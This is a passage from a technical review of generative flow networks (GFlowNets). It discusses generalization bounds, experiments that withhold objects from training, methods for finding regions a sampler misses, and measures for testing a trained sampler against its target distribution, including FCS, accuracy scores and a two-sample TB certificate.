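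*Streaming, Distributed, and Asynchronous Amortized Inference*, an overview of the research by Da Silva Henrique and Mesquita, says that the bounds demonstrate generalization to "unseen regions of the state graph". This is true only for objects that the training distribution could have produced but didn't, not for regions that the distribution excludes. Even a region that it does reach has almost no effect on the certificate if it reaches it only once in a million draws.

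The share of new draws that are unseen depends on the task. SIX6 has only 65,536 strings. If strings were drawn uniformly, 30,000 training draws would include about 37 percent of all strings, and about the same share of new draws would be repeats. The certificate averages over repeats and new strings together. Repeats would be rarer on larger spaces, so a low FCS there would be stronger evidence that the network generalizes.

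The guarantee also does not cover ordinary GFlowNet training, where each batch is sampled from a policy trained on earlier batches. Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge this and compare ordinary training to active learning, in which the learner influences what data it sees next. They suggest extending the theory with martingales, which can handle data that depend on the past, but leave this to later work. Until then, a practical option is to freeze the trained network and test it on fresh trajectories drawn from a fixed distribution.

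### Why long trajectories weaken the guarantees

Da Silva and colleagues derive two further bounds to find out what makes generalization hard. Both are oracle bounds, meaning they depend on quantities that usually cannot be computed.

One of them treats whole trajectories as the data. It limits the KL from target to sampler, which is sensitive to missing objects. To keep this KL finite, the policy always mixes in a share α of uniformly random steps. If a state has at most g possible next steps, each has probability at least α/g, and a trajectory of at most L steps has probability at least (α/g)^L. The theorem states that the KL is at most its measured value plus

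[L · log(g/α) − H] · √η,

where H is the entropy of the backward trajectories, a measure of how spread out they are. The penalty η is as before, with m replaced by the number of trajectories. The measured value requires trajectories that start from objects drawn from the target.

Long trajectories weaken the guarantee because each extra step adds log(g/α) to the worst case, and having more choices per step increases g. With 30,000 trajectories, a KL of 1,000 between posterior and prior, α = 0.01 and a uniform target, the extra term is about 5 for sets of six from 32 items and about 51 for strings of 60 bits. The bound is useless for these strings, because an untrained sampler that picks them uniformly has a KL of at most 41.6 for any target. The effect of length in this theorem is proportional to L, although the paper's overview describes it as logarithmic.

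Da Silva and colleagues also conclude that peaked targets are harder, because H is smaller for them. The proof of this part has a gap. It shows that the factor in brackets limits the average log-ratio of backward to forward probability, but then uses an inequality that requires a limit for every trajectory, so the stated bound can fail. Suppose one step chooses among 100 equally likely objects, α is 0.9, and a network fixed in advance gives one object a probability of 0.109 and each of the others 0.009. The 95 percent bound then fails for about 13 percent of samples of 1,000 trajectories.

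Applying the method to −log P_F(τ) alone repairs the argument, because this term has an upper limit that holds for every trajectory. The margin then depends on L · log(g/α) and not on H. Peaked targets still loosen the bound, because the mixture can represent the correct policy only if α is small. If one of two possible steps should have probability 0.001, α can't exceed 0.002. At that value, each step adds 6.9 to the worst case, compared with 5.3 when α is 0.01.

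The other oracle bound treats each building step as a data point, since a run produces many more steps than trajectories. Steps within a trajectory depend on each other, so the proof uses the difference between the DB loss at each step and its expected value given the current state. These differences average zero regardless of the earlier steps, so their running total is a martingale and stays close to zero with high probability, much like a sum of independent errors. The theorem requires an upper limit, U, on the DB loss of any step, which we could impose by capping the loss.

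Longer trajectories loosen the bound mainly because a fixed budget of steps gives fewer of them. The bound contains a term proportional to U times the KL between posterior and prior, divided by the number of trajectories. A budget of 600,000 steps gives 100,000 trajectories of six steps but only 10,000 of 60 steps, so this term is ten times as large for the longer ones. Counting steps therefore doesn't remove the dependence on the number of trajectories. The bound also depends directly on the maximum length, but only logarithmically. The result concerns the expected DB loss under the training policy, so it tells us about the samples only if that policy has good coverage.

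These results motivated Subgraph Asynchronous Learning (SAL), which splits the state graph at a fixed depth and trains a separate GFlowNet on each part. Another network then learns how much flow to send to each part, using the parts' flow estimates as rewards. In experiments by da Silva and colleagues, SAL reduced TV from 0.092 to 0.072 for sets of 16 items chosen from 32, and from 0.126 to 0.094 for sequences of eight symbols. For sets of 50 items chosen from 100, it reduced FCS from 0.061 to 0.045. The improvement may not come from shorter trajectories alone, because SAL used more total computation in the 100-item test. The single network trained for 60 seconds, while each part and the joining step had 30 seconds each. SAL also depends on accurate flow estimates and on varied starting points within each part. When the researchers multiplied one part's flow by 100, the combined sampler missed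 high-reward regions elsewhere. When they concentrated the starting points on a few states, SAL found 352 high-reward sets, compared with 5,553 for the single network.

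## Controlled experiments: hidden states and changed training data

On a small state graph, researchers can list every finished object and compute its exact probability under both the target and a trained sampler. They can then hide some objects during training and measure how much probability the sampler gives them. The training data are consistent with any rewards for the hidden objects, so that probability depends on how the network generalizes from the objects it has seen.

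### Hidden cells on a grid

In 2024, Krichel and colleagues ran such a test on two-dimensional hypergrids where the reward is high in nine regions and 0.001 elsewhere. They hid about three quarters of the cells at random, from 48 of 64 on the smallest grid to 675 of 900 on the largest, with three sizes in between. They measured accuracy by the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS), the average KL from each of the two distributions to their midpoint. JS is zero when the distributions agree and never exceeds log 2 (0.69), even if the sampler gives some cells zero probability.

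The paper describes the hiding in two ways. According to the text, the loss skips every trajectory that contains a hidden cell, but according to a caption, the builder may pass through hidden cells but not stop there. Only the second version seems workable. Each cell offers two moves, each with about a 1/4 chance of leading to a visible cell, so the expected number of fully visible paths halves with every move, and the first version would leave on average only about one path beyond the starting cell.

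With hidden cells, DB came slightly closer to the target than TB, averaged over seven runs. The paper plots the divergences without giving numbers. Krichel and colleagues hypothesize that DB does better because it learns the flow through each cell as well as the policy, and a network can extend a smooth pattern of flows to the hidden cells. They call for tests on harder problems. Alternatively, DB might just train faster on these grids. Comparing how much hiding cells increases the divergence under each loss would help separate the two explanations.

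A variant called forward-looking DB did best. It computes the flow through a state as the state's own reward times a learned factor. Hu and colleagues note that in a tabular model this only shifts the log-flows by fixed amounts. On the grid, it may have undermined the test, because every cell is a possible stopping place with its own reward. If the builder passes through a hidden cell and the formula uses the true reward there, the network receives the information that the test was meant to hide. Krichel and colleagues also caution that rewards for unfinished objects are seldom available in practical problems.

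Random hiding is a fairly mild test, because about 90 percent of the hidden cells away from the edges have a visible cell among their eight neighbors. Two further runs with DB tested cells more moves from the start than any cell where training trajectories could stop. When trajectories could stop only within seven moves of the start, the sampler placed the unseen high-reward regions correctly. When the limit was twelve moves on a larger grid, it did worse on cells with a coordinate of 14 or 15.

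The range of the coordinates may explain the difference. The builder can't reach any coordinate above 12 in twelve moves, so the network had to extrapolate to inputs it had never received. If the first run used the 8-by-8 grid, seven moves were enough to reach every coordinate value, and the hidden cells only combined those values in new ways. The evidence is thin, since the paper shows one learned distribution for each limit and no error figures.

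### Withholding graphs and their descendants

Atanackovic and Bengio (2024), in *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks*, use a harder benchmark, which consists of all 72,296 graphs with up to seven nodes, each in one of two colors. The builder may stop at any of these graphs. The easiest reward, "counting", depends only on the number of nodes of each color. "Neighbors" depends on how many nodes have an even number of neighbors of the opposite color, and "cliques" depends on groups of four fully connected nodes with at least three of the same color. The log-rewards run from −10 to 0, so the best graphs have about 22,000 times the reward of the worst.

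The researchers built a test set by picking graphs with at least six nodes and withholding each one from training, along with every graph that can grow from it. They removed 10 percent of the space with about 35 picks. Some six-node structures therefore never appeared in training, even as parts of larger graphs. The researchers compare this to drug discovery, where most molecular fragments above a certain size never appear in training.

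They examined three hypotheses about why GFlowNets generalize:

1. A sampler's own trajectories make a good training distribution.
2. Flows and policies have a regular structure that a network can learn.
3. The difficulty depends more on how complex the reward is for a network than on how the reward values are distributed.

To test whether networks can learn flows, Atanackovic and Bengio computed the exact flows and trained networks to predict them directly, without a GFlowNet loss. The resulting samplers were accurate, and most matched or beat GFlowNets trained online with access to every graph. So a network can represent these flows and extend them to new graphs, and part of the difficulty of ordinary training must come from having to infer the flows from rewards. The test is somewhat easy because, as the researchers acknowledge, the flow through a visible graph includes the rewards of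 withheld graphs built from it.

Another experiment compared how fast networks fit true and scrambled data. With the true rewards or the true policy, the training error fell from the start. With random policies, or with rewards shuffled among the graphs, it stayed flat for a while and then dropped, a typical sign of memorization. With the correct policy for the shuffled rewards, the error followed a pattern in between. Even when rewards are shuffled, the flow through a graph depends on which graphs can grow from it, so the network has some regularity to learn. The evidence is indirect because it comes from training error, not error on withheld graphs.

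For the third hypothesis, the researchers skewed the rewards toward higher values without changing their order. This hardly affected accuracy, but the choice among counting, neighbors and cliques did make a difference. They tested only one family of transformations and note that rewards concentrated on few objects would still make exploration harder.

Tests of the first hypothesis gave the most striking results. The researchers trained GFlowNets offline by drawing finished graphs from a chosen distribution, for example uniformly or according to the current error, and walking backward at random to obtain trajectories. On neighbors and cliques, training with some of these distributions failed badly even when every graph was available. With 10 percent of the graphs withheld, offline training performed poorly on all three tasks with every distribution. In online training on the two harder tasks,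 moving the sampling policy toward uniform coverage also increased the error.

Offline training worked on a 64-by-64 grid and on strings of up to 15 bits, so the failure depends on the problem. The comparison favors online training because the researchers hid no graphs during online training. They acknowledge that their study doesn't explicitly test how well a GFlowNet generalizes when it trains on its own samples.

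### A good reward model in a bad sampler

The networks that failed as samplers had still learned the reward. A GFlowNet's implicit reward for a graph is its estimated flow through the graph times its probability of stopping there. In Atanackovic and Bengio's offline runs, this number stayed reasonably accurate even for withheld graphs, and the samplers also ranked those graphs well. The table shows the rank correlation with the true rewards, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The regression columns are for a network trained only to predict rewards.

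| Task | All withheld graphs: regression | All withheld graphs: offline TB | Best 100: regression | Best 100: offline TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliques | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Neighbors | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Counting | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

The samplers gave too little total probability to the graphs they had trained on and too much to withheld ones, especially those with high rewards. This got worse as the training set grew, with the highest-reward withheld graphs taking up more of the probability.

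In the eight-leaf tree, a network can match the reward of every training string and still sample from the wrong distribution. Suppose every string has a reward of 1 and training includes all of them except 111. The network sends 93 units of flow from the state "11" to 111 instead of 1. To balance this, it estimates the flow through "11" as 94, the flow through "1" as 96 and the total flow as 100. The other seven strings still receive exactly one unit each, so the loss is zero on every training trajectory. But the sampler produces 111 in 93 percent of runs, and TV is 0.805.

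The network can still estimate the flow through 111 as 1, because the other three-bit strings follow that pattern. Its implicit reward for 111 is then exactly right. The mismatch is on the edge from "11" to 111, which carries 93 units of flow into a state whose estimated flow is 1, and no training trajectory contains that edge. The network can predict a reward using only its outputs at one state, but to sample correctly it needs the right probabilities at every choice along the way, including those of branches that never appear in training.

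Training on the sampler's own trajectories would expose this error at once, since 93 percent of them would end in 111 with a TB loss of about 20. A sampler's own trajectories show which objects it produces too often, but they miss those it rarely or never produces, as in the two-object network. An offline data set can include those missing objects, but it doesn't reveal whether the sampler produces too many objects outside the data set.

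### Different flows that fit the same rewards

Many flows can match the same rewards, and how a network treats unseen objects also depends on which one it has learned. Shen, Bengio and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* that the choice of flow matters when training has covered only part of the space, because it determines which partial objects the network learns to build.

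In Shen and colleagues' example, the builder adds letters at either end of a string. Two strings of n letters have the same reward and share a piece of k letters, which presumably accounts for the reward. Every trajectory to a string passes through exactly one of its k-letter pieces. With n = 10 and k = 4, there are seven such pieces. A uniform backward policy removes letters from the two ends with equal probability, so a trajectory passes through the middle piece with probability 20/64 and through the first and last pieces with probability 1/64 each. Averaged over all positions, the shared piece receives a seventh of each string's flow. In general, the total flow through the shared piece, from both strings, is on average 2/(n − k) times the flow through all the other pieces of one string, which is a third in this case.

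Learning the backward policy with TB doesn't reliably help. Shen and colleagues prove that, in a simplified tabular model, the shared piece gains less flow per update than the other pieces combined, unless it already carries at least as much flow as they do. Trajectories with more flow come up more often in training and so gain still more.

If most of the flow went through the shared piece, the network would learn to build that piece often and so also reach unseen strings that contain it. This brings the sampler closer to the target if those strings also have high rewards. But if the two strings share the piece by coincidence, the sampler will produce too many low-reward strings.

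Shen and colleagues therefore proposed guided trajectory balance, which trains the backward policy to prefer partial objects that occur in the high-reward objects found so far. The sampler is still exact at zero loss. They combined this method with replay of high-reward objects and a network that scores possible next states instead of actions.

Shen and colleagues measured performance mainly by the average reward of the samples, and the results were mixed. On the SIX6 task, plain TB reached 98.0 percent of the correct average after 800,000 samples, about 12 for every possible string. The guided version reached the correct average after about 73,000 samples (4,560 rounds of 16). On PHO4, a similar task with ten-letter DNA strings, plain TB reached 78 percent and the guided version 73 percent. On a molecule task, the guided version had found 867 modes by round 10,000, compared with 140 for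 TB. A correct average doesn't guarantee a correct distribution, and they withheld no objects, so the experiments don't directly test whether better flows improve generalization.

### Finding what the sampler misses

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 instead try to direct training toward regions that the sampler neglects. *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (Raykov and Veiga, 2026) gives a short overview. The Adaptive Teacher method trains a second sampler to find trajectories on which the first has a large loss. SA-GFN gives its second sampler a bonus for novelty. Boosted GFlowNets train a series of samplers, each on the reward that its predecessors missed.

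*Avoid What You Know*, from February 2026, uses a more direct criterion called divergent trajectory balance. It compares the main sampler's implicit reward for each object with the true reward. If the implicit reward is at least a fraction α of the true one, a second sampler learns to avoid the object. Otherwise, it learns to produce the object in proportion to a power of the object's reward. The main sampler trains on trajectories from both samplers.

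In the two-object network, the implicit reward of A is correct and that of B is a million times too small. With α = 0.2, as in some of the paper's experiments, and the power set to 1, the ideal second sampler would produce only B. The method weights the two sources of trajectories by their estimated total flows, so half of the training weight would fall on B. But the second sampler has to find B first. If both samplers have collapsed onto A, the new loss on average pushes the second one away from A but provides no information about where other rewards are. Because of the threshold, the second sampler also leaves moderate errors to ordinary training. For example, with α = 0.2 and a correct Z, if the first sampler gives one of four equal regions only 30 percent of its correct probability, the second sampler ignores that region, even though the TV is 0.175.

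The paper reports TV for a grid and for a random walk with several separate high-reward regions. On both, the method fitted the target better than Adaptive Teacher, SA-GFN and random exploration did. In the other tasks, which include bit strings, knapsack problems and peptides, the researchers tracked only the high-reward objects found.

*Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita, October 2026), by an overlapping team, points out that the expected loss on a sampler's trajectories can fall in two ways. The network can correct its errors, or it can stop producing the trajectories on which it makes them. In the two-object network, lowering B's probability from one in a million to one in a billion would cut the expected TB loss by a factor of more than 400 while making the sampler slightly worse. Standard training avoids this problem by treating the training distribution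 as fixed when it computes each gradient.

Their method, Negative Reinforce Dynamics (NRD), reverses the second effect. In addition to the usual TB update, it raises the probability of trajectories with a negative log-imbalance, which receive too little flow, in proportion to their loss. It doesn't do this for trajectories that receive too much flow, because making them more likely would increase their error and cause them to be sampled even more often. When B is sampled in the two-object network, its effect on the policy is about eight times as strong as under TB. But NRD acts only on trajectories sampled during training, so it can't help with a region that neither the policy nor random exploration ever reaches.

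Dall'Antonia and colleagues measured both distribution error and discoveries. On a target of two concentric rings, NRD reached an estimated TV of 0.110, compared with 0.639 for TB. The outer ring holds about 80 percent of the target probability, so a sampler that fitted the inner ring perfectly and never reached the outer one would have a TV of about 0.8. NRD also had the lowest average TV on the other three grid problems, although SA-GFN came close on one.

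The rankings changed when the researchers measured discoveries, so a method's success at finding good objects is a poor guide to how well it fits the target. In a search for peptides that a classifier rates as probably antimicrobial, NRD found 11,637, the method from *Avoid What You Know* 2,674, Adaptive Teacher 218, TB 111 and SA-GFN 81. On eight other tasks, scored by the average log-reward of the best 200 objects seen in training, NRD came first only once. The method from *Avoid What You Know* led on four sequence tasks and TB on two tasks with bags of items, though many of the differences were small relative to the variation between runs.

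Raykov and Veiga change the size of the updates but not how trajectories are chosen. Their method uses the natural gradient, which rescales each parameter change by how much it alters the distribution of trajectories. For a tabular policy, that effect is proportional to how often the sampler visits the state, so the rescaling strengthens updates at rarely visited states. In the two-object network, it would turn the tiny gradient for the log-odds of B into one of about 14. But if every trajectory in a batch ends in A, the batch contains no information about B to rescale. Raykov and Veiga report that their method can improve convergence and the match to the target distribution, including on a task with real protein-signaling data.

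### What small problems can show

In most of these experiments, the researchers measured distribution error only where training could visit every object many times. The table shows this for four of the problems. The counts for the two grids and the peptides apply to NRD and TB, which use a single sampler.

| Problem | Finished objects | Training trajectories | Trajectories per object | Main measure |
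|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15-by-15 grid (Dall'Antonia and colleagues) | 225 | 5.1 million | 23,000 | Estimated TV |
| Two rings (Dall'Antonia and colleagues) | 961 | 2.7 million | 2,800 | Estimated TV |
| SIX6 strings (Shen and colleagues) | 65,536 | 800,000 | 12 | Average reward |
| Peptides (Dall'Antonia and colleagues) | about 6 trillion | 12 million | 0.000002 | Distinct peptides found |

Small problems are good for exposing failures. TB misrepresented the two rings even though training supplied about 2,800 trajectories per location, so a shortage of data can't explain the error. The trajectories must have gone to the wrong places, or the network learned poorly from them. Exact probabilities also let researchers distinguish faults that otherwise look alike, such as a wrong reward model and a wrong division of the total probability.

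Success on a small problem is harder to extend to a large one. Atanackovic and Bengio's networks could train on 90 percent of the graphs, but training on a space like the 120-bit strings covers almost none of it. Every withheld graph had six or seven nodes, so none was larger than the largest training graphs. The rewards also followed simple rules, and Atanackovic and Bengio caution that their tasks may be structured very differently from real problems. A real reward could be more regular or less, so we can't assume that accuracy always falls as the space grows. For example, the network that learned to choose 6 of 64 items needed to train on only a tiny share of the possible sets.

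Random exploration may also miss most of a space of trillions of peptides, and counting discoveries won't show how much was missed. Dall'Antonia and colleagues drew 1,000 peptides at each of 31 points in training, so no method could have found more than 31,000. More than 300 billion ten-letter peptides begin with any given amino acid. If enough of those passed the classifier, a sampler that produced only those could reach the maximum count while missing every other part of the target.

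## Measurement: testing a trained sampler against its target

We can't go through trillions of objects to compute the total variation distance (TV). But we can compute the reward of any single object, and often the probability that the sampler produces it. With these two numbers for a modest sample of objects, we can test the sampler's distribution, not only which objects it finds.

### The probability of a single object

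The probability P(x) that the sampler produces x is the sum of P_F(τ) over all trajectories that end in x. If a string grows only at its right end, only one trajectory leads to it, and P(x) is the product of the step probabilities.

We can often compute the sum exactly even when there are many trajectories. The builder can add the items of a 16-item set in about 21 trillion orders, but it can pass through only 65,536 different subsets. We can therefore use dynamic programming. Starting from the empty set, we compute the probability of reaching each subset by summing, over its parents, the probability of reaching the parent times the probability of the step from that parent to the subset. This takes about 524,000 step probabilities. *Evaluating GFlowNet from Partial Episodes for Stable and Flexible Policy-Based Training* (Niu, Wu and Qian, 2026) uses dynamic programming to compute the exact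 TV on two-dimensional grids of up to 256 by 256 cells and on three-dimensional grids.

For molecules and large graphs, this may involve too many intermediate states. We can then estimate P(x) by drawing trajectories backward from x with the backward policy and averaging the ratio P_F(τ)/P_B(τ). The estimate is correct on average, because weighting each ratio by P_B(τ) and summing over the trajectories that end at x gives the sum of P_F(τ), which is P(x). In the balanced network that fills in three bits in any order, every ratio is (1/48)/(1/6), or 1/8, so one trajectory is enough.

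The estimate becomes unreliable when the sampler and the backward policy assign very different probabilities to the routes to the same object. Suppose the sampler chooses the bits correctly but fills them in from left to right in 95 percent of its runs and uses each of the other five orders in 1 percent. The backward policy gives all six orders equal probability. The ratio is then 0.71 for the left-to-right order and 0.0075 for each of the others. The average over the six orders is the correct 0.125, but ten backward trajectories have a 16 percent chance of missing the left-to-right order, in which case the estimate is 0.0075.

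Averaging the logarithms of the ratios makes the problem worse. Niu and colleagues derive an identity that implies this average equals log P(x) minus the KL divergence from the backward policy's routes to the sampler's routes. In the example, the KL divergence is 2.05, so even with unlimited trajectories, exponentiating the average would give 0.016 instead of the true P(x) of 0.125.

With 16 items, a sampler that always adds them in ascending order uses one order out of 21 trillion. Random backward trajectories would practically never follow that order, so the estimate would be close to zero for every set. The method works best for networks that are already close to balance and can fail badly for those far from it, which most need testing. One safeguard that takes little computation is to record the trajectories the sampler itself uses. P(x) can't be smaller than P_F(τ) for any single trajectory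 τ to x, so if any recorded trajectory to x has a P_F(τ) above the estimate, the estimate is too low. For graphs with symmetries, the ratios also need the correction described earlier.

### Comparing small sets of objects

Flow consistency in sub-graphs (FCS), the quantity that the PAC-Bayes bounds limit, uses these probabilities to test the sampler. Da Silva and colleagues introduced it in the same paper as the perturbation theorem. We draw a random set of β objects and rescale the sampler's probabilities to sum to 1 within the set. We rescale the rewards the same way and compute the TV between the two resulting distributions. FCS is the average of this TV over many random sets. The total reward cancels in the rescaling, so we don't need to know it.

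Suppose three objects A, B and C have rewards of 1, 1 and 2. The target probabilities are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and the sampler produces the objects with probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The true TV is 0.15. With sets of two objects, there are three possible comparisons.

| Set | Sampler, rescaled | Target, rescaled | TV within the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.30 |
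| A and C | 0.44, 0.56 | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.11 |
| B and C | 0.17, 0.83 | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.17 |

If all three sets are equally likely, FCS is 0.19, somewhat more than TV. With sets of three objects, FCS equals TV. Da Silva and colleagues prove that FCS is zero exactly when TV is zero, as long as every set of size β has a positive chance of being drawn.

FCS can also be smaller than TV. Suppose the space consists of two regions with equally many objects and equal rewards, and the sampler is uniform within each region but visits the first in 90 percent of runs. TV is 0.4. With sets of two objects, half of the sets lie within one region and show no error, so FCS is about 0.2. Larger sets resemble the whole space more closely. A set of 128 objects usually contains a similar number from each region, so its TV is close to 0.4.

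Da Silva and colleagues compared FCS with the exact TV on two tasks, building sets and building sequences. The rank correlation was 0.99 for sets and 0.90 for sequences, and FCS took as little as a thousandth of the computing time. In the main experiments, they used 32 random subsets of up to 128 objects each, drawn from batches of trajectories that a fixed policy generated. So on these tasks, a few thousand objects were enough to rank samplers by accuracy nearly correctly.

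Both tasks had additive log-rewards, which spread the errors over many objects. FCS is much less reliable when all the error is in a few objects, as in the earlier example with two special objects among a million ordinary ones.

The theory connecting the two measures doesn't fill this gap. If N is the number of objects, and the random sets are drawn in proportion to the sampler's total probability for each set, da Silva and colleagues prove that

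|TV − FCS| ≤ N/(2β) · e,

where e is the largest error in the total probability of any β objects. For sets of 16 items chosen from 32, N is about 601 million. With β = 128, the factor in front of e is about 2.3 million. We also can't observe e, because finding the worst set would require knowing the errors on all objects.

The right-hand side is at least as large as TV whenever β is at most a third of N. Either the objects the sampler produces too often or those it produces too seldom make up at most half of the space. The errors in that group add up to TV, so if the group has at least β objects, its β largest errors add up to at least 2β/N of TV. Multiplying by N/(2β) gives at least TV. A similar argument covers smaller groups. The upper limit on TV would therefore hold even without FCS in it. The strong correlations are evidence that FCS is useful on problems like the ones tested, but the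 inequality adds no guarantee for other problems.

A finite number of random sets adds further uncertainty. With 32 sets and 95 percent confidence, the version of the bound for measured values has an extra margin of 0.43. A sharper standard inequality reduces this to 0.22, which is still too wide to certify a good sampler.

Niu and colleagues used FCS to compare training methods on graphs of cause and effect among ten variables. There are about 4 × 10¹⁸ such graphs. FCS is a biased estimate of TV, as the three-object example shows, although they describe it as unbiased. It still helped them compare methods, because four methods found graphs of similar diversity but only two of those did well on FCS. Each measurement covered at most 4,096 graphs, so a low value doesn't show how accurately the sampler handles graphs that the random sets seldom include.

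Niu and colleagues also warn against a common way of reporting errors on small problems, which divides the sum of absolute probability differences by the number of objects. On a 256-by-256 grid, this average cannot exceed about 0.00003, so even a completely wrong sampler appears accurate.

### What rewards and mode counts miss

Most papers rely on simpler measures, such as the number of modes found in training, the average reward of the best objects found, or the average reward of the final samples. Shen and colleagues compared the last of these with the average reward that the target distribution would give. Later papers turned the comparison into a score called accuracy. *Local Search GFlowNets* (2023) defines it as

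accuracy = 100 · min(average reward of the samples / average reward under the target, 1).

Shen and colleagues mainly wanted to detect samplers that produce too many low-reward objects, which they consider a primary practical challenge in training. The score does detect these, but because it is capped at 100, a sampler that produces too many high-reward objects gets a perfect score. Suppose nine objects have a reward of 1 and a tenth has a reward of 9. The target gives the tenth object half the probability, for an average reward of 5. A sampler that always produces the tenth object has an average reward of 9 and an accuracy of 100, although its TV is 0.5.

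An exact sampler would usually do slightly worse on this test. With 100 draws, its average reward varies by about 0.4 around 5. Because the score is capped, averages above 5 don't offset those below it, and the mean score is about 97. *Local Search GFlowNets* nevertheless uses this score to conclude that its method matches the target distribution in most cases.

Even without the cap, a sampler can match the target's average reward while giving every object the wrong probability, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. For example, with rewards of 1, 2 and 3, the target probabilities are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. A sampler with probabilities of 1/3, 0 and 2/3 has the same average reward, 7/3, but its TV is 1/3. Shen and colleagues also used the Anderson–Darling test to compare the whole distribution of sampled rewards with the correct one. This test can't reveal a missing object if another object with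 the same reward is sampled in its place. In the two-object network, A and B have the same reward, so the distribution of sampled rewards is exactly right although B is missing.

Another popular measure is the rank correlation between the sampler's probabilities and the rewards on held-out objects. Shen and colleagues point out that this correlation can be perfect even when the distribution is wrong. If two objects have rewards of 1 and 3, a sampler that follows the squared rewards gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 instead of 0.25 and 0.75, but still ranks them correctly. The slope of log-probability against log-reward is more informative, because it is 1 for a correct sampler. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier molecule experiment with a slope of 0.58. At that slope, an object with 1,000 times the reward of another is only about 55 times as likely to be sampled.

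Da Silva and colleagues tested three of these measures on samplers they had proved to be wrong. The samplers were variants of two methods that provide a training signal before the object is finished. One is the forward-looking method from the grid experiments. The other, LED-GFlowNets ("learning energy decompositions"), learns how much each step contributes to the log-reward. In both methods, the flow through a state includes a learned factor. This factor must be 1 at a finished object so that the flow there equals the reward.

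The faulty variants leave the factor at finished objects free. If we add up the balance equations along a trajectory, the steps' contributions combine into the reward, and zero loss gives

P(x) proportional to R(x) · r(x),

where r(x) is whatever factor the network has learned for x. Two objects with equal rewards and factors of 9 and 1 would appear in 90 and 10 percent of samples. Since r can be any positive function, zero loss is compatible with any distribution that gives every object a positive probability. The outcome then depends on the starting weights and the course of training, and the results did vary a lot between runs.

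The table shows the accuracy scores, with the standard TB network as the sound alternative. The PHO4 task, with ten-letter DNA strings, had no obvious partial reward for the forward-looking method to use.

| Task | Faulty LED | Faulty forward-looking | TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of 16 items from 32 | 100 | 100 | 93.7 |
| Bags of 8 items from 16 types | 100 | 100 | 81.4 |
| PHO4 | 100 | not tested | 97.0 |

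The faulty variants also found more modes and better top objects during training. Only FCS ranked the TB network first. The faulty variants would have been the better choice for someone who just wants a list of good candidates, but their sample frequencies are not reliable as probabilities.

The fault occurred in published experiments. Da Silva and colleagues got similar results with the public code for forward-looking GFlowNets. They also wrote to the LED paper's lead author, who confirmed that its code for the set task left the final flows free. The lead author added that the code base for this task came from the forward-looking paper, and that the other LED experiments were correct. The usual measures improved with the mistake, so they had not exposed it.

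### A certificate from two samples

None of these measures puts a guaranteed limit on TV. Lei and colleagues derive one from the TB loss on two random samples. One sample consists of n trajectories from the sampler. For the other, we draw m objects from the true target distribution and walk backward from each. If the TB loss is at most c² on every trajectory in both samples, then with confidence 1 − 2α,

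TV ≤ e^(2c) − 1 + log(1/α)/m + log(1/α)/n.

For 95 percent confidence, α is 0.025 and log(1/α) is 3.69. With c = 0.05 and 1,000 trajectories from each side, the first part is 0.105 and the other two are 0.0037 each, so TV is at most about 0.11. The formula doesn't depend on the number of objects, so 1,000 trajectories from each side give the same guarantee for eight strings as for 10³⁶.

In the proof, a trajectory is bad if its loss exceeds c². If bad trajectories had a total probability of more than 0.0037 under either the target or the sampler, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 draws from that distribution would be below 2.5 percent. So if none appear in either set of draws, then with 95 percent confidence their total probability is at most 0.0037 under both distributions, and they can add at most their own probability to TV. On all other trajectories, the log-imbalance lies between −c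 and c, which limits the remaining error much as in the bound that assumes a small loss everywhere.

Like that bound, this limit can be tightened. If we remove the bad trajectories and rescale, the earlier argument gives a TV of at most tanh(c/2) for the rest. Putting the bad trajectories back adds at most their probability on each side. In the example, the guarantee improves from 0.11 to about 0.03. We also don't have to choose c in advance, because we can set it to the largest log-imbalance in the two samples. The confidence level applies to one test of a frozen network on fresh samples. If we test repeatedly during training and stop at the first success, the chance of a false certificate is higher.

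The two-object network shows why the target sample is necessary. A thousand of the network's own trajectories would almost certainly all end in A and make the sampler look nearly perfect. But about half of the target sample would end in B, where the log-imbalance is −13.8, and the certificate would correctly be vacuous. The sampler's own trajectories are needed to catch the opposite mistake, sampling some objects far too often. If half of a sampler's runs end in objects that together hold a millionth of the target probability, a thousand draws from the target would probably include none of them.

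Drawing from the true target is easy only on test problems where we can list all the objects. In most real applications, it is the task we trained the GFlowNet to do. Lei and colleagues therefore suggest drawing instead from a buffer of the highest-reward objects found so far, in proportion to reward, and keeping only the sampler's trajectories that end in the buffer. The same formula then bounds the TV between the sampler and the target, each restricted to the buffer and renormalized.

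This restricted certificate gives no information about the rest of the space. If the buffer for the two-object network contains only A, both rescaled distributions give A a probability of 1, and the certificate is close to perfect. Lei and colleagues note that the guarantee extends to the whole space if the buffer holds almost all of the total reward and the learned Z matches the buffer's reward. The second condition is easy to check, but the two-object network meets it, because its Z and A's reward are both half of Z*. Checking the first condition requires knowing Z*.

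Lei and colleagues expect that a modest buffer usually captures most of the reward. This is hard to judge in their own RNA task, which has about 268 million sequences and a buffer of 10,000, leaving almost 27,000 sequences outside the buffer for each one in it. The reward is a predicted binding strength raised to the 20th power, which strongly favors the best sequences. But if the sequences outside the buffer had 60 percent of the binding strength of those in it, they would account for about half of the total reward.

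### Reference flow

A single trajectory with a large loss is enough to make the certificate useless, and such trajectories also cause loss spikes. Lei and colleagues address both problems with the selective extra flow mentioned earlier, which they call reference flow. It reduces any log-imbalance larger than c, in either direction, to exactly c. In the two-object network with c = 0.5, the reference flow on B's trajectory is about 1.5 times B's reward, and the trajectory's loss falls from 191 to 0.25.

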